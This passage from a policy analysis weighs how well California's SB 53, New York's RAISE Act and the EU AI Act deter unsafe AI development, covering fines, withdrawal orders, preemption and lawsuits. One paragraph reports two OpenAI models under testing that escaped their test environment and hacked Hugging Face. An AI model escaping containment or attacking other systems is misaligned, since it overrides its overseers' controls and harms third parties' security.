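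Real orders are weaker than this. A withdrawal order in Europe stops sales there, but the developer can keep training its next model and selling the current one elsewhere. The order then resembles a boycott, which has little effect in a short race, although the developer may need the European income to pay for research. An order can also come too late. An unsafe developer wins in round 67, so an investigation that takes 70 rounds would end after the race is over.

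A provider might also ignore the order, which carries the same 3% cap under Article 101 as other breaches. If withdrawing a model would cost 10% of turnover and one fine were the only consequence, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying. The Commission could presumably fine a provider again for continuing to refuse, and the article mentions periodic payments but sets no rate for them.

In New York, the Attorney General will be able to seek injunctions, and PYMNTS expects some developers may have to accept orders that change how they operate. A bill that senators were drafting in September 2026 would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a model before release would avoid the problem of orders that arrive too late, though it wouldn't necessarily stop a developer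 from using the model internally to build the next one.

### Developers write the rules they can break

"Unsafe" has a fixed meaning in the race model, whereas under SB 53 it depends largely on what a developer has put in its own framework. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. They have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

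This gives developers a reason to promise less. Each specific commitment in a framework adds a way to break the law, so a vague framework leaves few ways to break it. Stelling and colleagues found wording as loose as "may consider" in most of the frameworks they examined before SB 53 took effect, and a cautious lawyer would now recommend such wording. The pledge model doesn't capture this incentive because every developer in it accepts or refuses the same pledge.

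Disclosure can also make developers safer by making it easier to check on them. Users, journalists and insurers can read a published framework, and in *Trust or Check?* easy checking kept most developers safe even when the fine alone was far too small to do so. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. A small fine matters less in a law with that purpose, as long as companies report honestly. However, SB 53 keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks out of public records, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals for incidents.

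### When a developer can leave

Developers in the models can't leave the market to avoid a regulator, but real developers can keep a product out of a country. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release an upcoming model in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Its dispute was mainly over data protection, not the AI Act.

Suppose a developer makes 20% of its sales in Europe, and a quarter of those sales is profit. Europe is then worth 5% of its worldwide turnover each year, so an expected fine of 1.5% under the Act isn't enough to make it leave. It would do better to stay, break the rules and risk the fine. It might leave if compliance cost more than 5% of turnover, or if an order stopped it from selling its best model. Such an order would do the most to slow an unsafe developer, but it is also the penalty most likely to make Europeans lose access to a product. Losing access wouldn't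 protect them from misuse by people elsewhere.

Leaving California is less likely to help, because SB 53 defines a large frontier developer by its computing power and revenue, not by where its offices are.

### Legislatures copy one another

So far, American legislatures have mostly copied the same duties and settled on low fines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring safety frameworks, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Critics of regulation often worry that states will instead each impose different rules, while supporters worry that states will compete to have the weakest ones.

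An earlier draft of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million. The Assembly committee lists the cut to $1 million among the changes made to satisfy opponents. New York then reduced its own fines to bring them closer to California's. Similar laws in more states wouldn't restore much deterrence. If all fifty states copied SB 53 and each had a one-half chance of catching the same violation, the developer with $20 billion in sales would expect to pay at most $25 million, a twelfth of the expected European fine.

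Copying can also lead to stricter rules. OpenAI, which opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, now supports "reverse federalism", its term for compatible state laws eventually becoming a national standard. It has backed versions in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements than SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

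### Washington's attempts to override the states

President Trump's administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI separately. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of 9 January, set up a team of lawyers for this purpose and argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. In April, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, the only state AI law that Trump's executive order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department says the Colorado law concerns discrimination by systems used for purposes such as mortgage lending and student admissions, so the case is weak evidence of whether SB 53 would survive a challenge.

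Congress could override state laws more directly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws and place a duty of care on AI companies, but talks on it had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

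Overriding SB 53 would remove very little deterrence, since its fines are so small. Losing the frameworks and incident reports it requires would matter more. A federal law with a working power to block models would deter unsafe development far better than fifty state laws with small fines, but a three-year ban on state laws combined with weak federal duties would be worse than keeping the state laws. Roll Call reports that a safety group criticised the House draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

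### Lawsuits by victims and employees

None of the main models includes a victim who can sue. SB 53 doesn't let private citizens sue over a breach either, according to the National Law Review. Latham & Watkins writes that it does let whistleblowers sue if a company violates their rights, and recover their legal fees. This protection probably raises the chance of detection, because employees know about skipped precautions before anyone else. It covers only staff who work on the relevant risks, and legislators removed contractors from it.

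Victims may still be able to sue for negligence under ordinary law, and damages could be far larger than the fines. Suppose cutting corners creates a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and victims would recover half of their losses. The developer's expected cost is then $5 million, ten times the expected fine for violating SB 53. Unlike a fine based on turnover, damages also grow with the harm to outsiders.

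Lawsuits work better for accidents than for misuse. The victim of a fraud or a cyberattack has to show that a particular company's model contributed to the harm and that better precautions would have prevented it. The company will blame the criminal, often with some justification.

### The case that these laws deter too little

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials decided the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Legislators had earlier narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If an event doesn't count as a breach, the chance of a fine is zero, no matter how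 large the fine is.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, including conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The company paused part of its training for two weeks. Pressure from outside SB 53 may have delayed OpenAI more than the law could have.

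Detection is weak even for conduct that the law covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the lack of a systematic way to verify compliance, which means enforcement depends on news reports, tips and official suspicion. An early draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them. In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, considers the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

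Companies evidently have reasons to comply besides avoiding the fine. If a serious framework costs $10 million a year to write and follow (an invented figure), neither developer in the earlier table would adopt one just to avoid an expected fine of $500,000. Yet the largest companies published frameworks before any law required them. Reputation, contracts and fear of stricter laws probably explain more of their behaviour than a fine of this size, so the fine is a poor safeguard against a company that doesn't care about them.

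### The case that they burden low-risk work

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. Hochul similarly complained that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws because they might add to a patchwork of conflicting standards.

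These objections have some merit, but they are mostly predictions and apply least to SB 53 and the final RAISE Act. Both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the duties, so the Justice Department's concern for start-ups is a poor argument against them. A large developer of a harmless model does have to produce documents that protect nobody, but filing them doesn't stop it from taking useful risks, whereas penalties in the models' innovation zone do. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of sales for the smaller developer in the example and 0.05% for the larger one.

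This criticism applies more strongly to European law. The basic duties apply to providers of general-purpose models whether or not a model poses systemic risks, and the maximum fine under Article 101 is the higher of two limits. A start-up with €5 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million, three times its annual sales. Such a fine is unlikely because the article also requires fines to be proportionate, but a young company's investors may not want to rely on that.

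Computing power can also understate a model's danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and some of those models will fall below California's threshold. When the legislature passed SB 53, it acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the thresholds every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.
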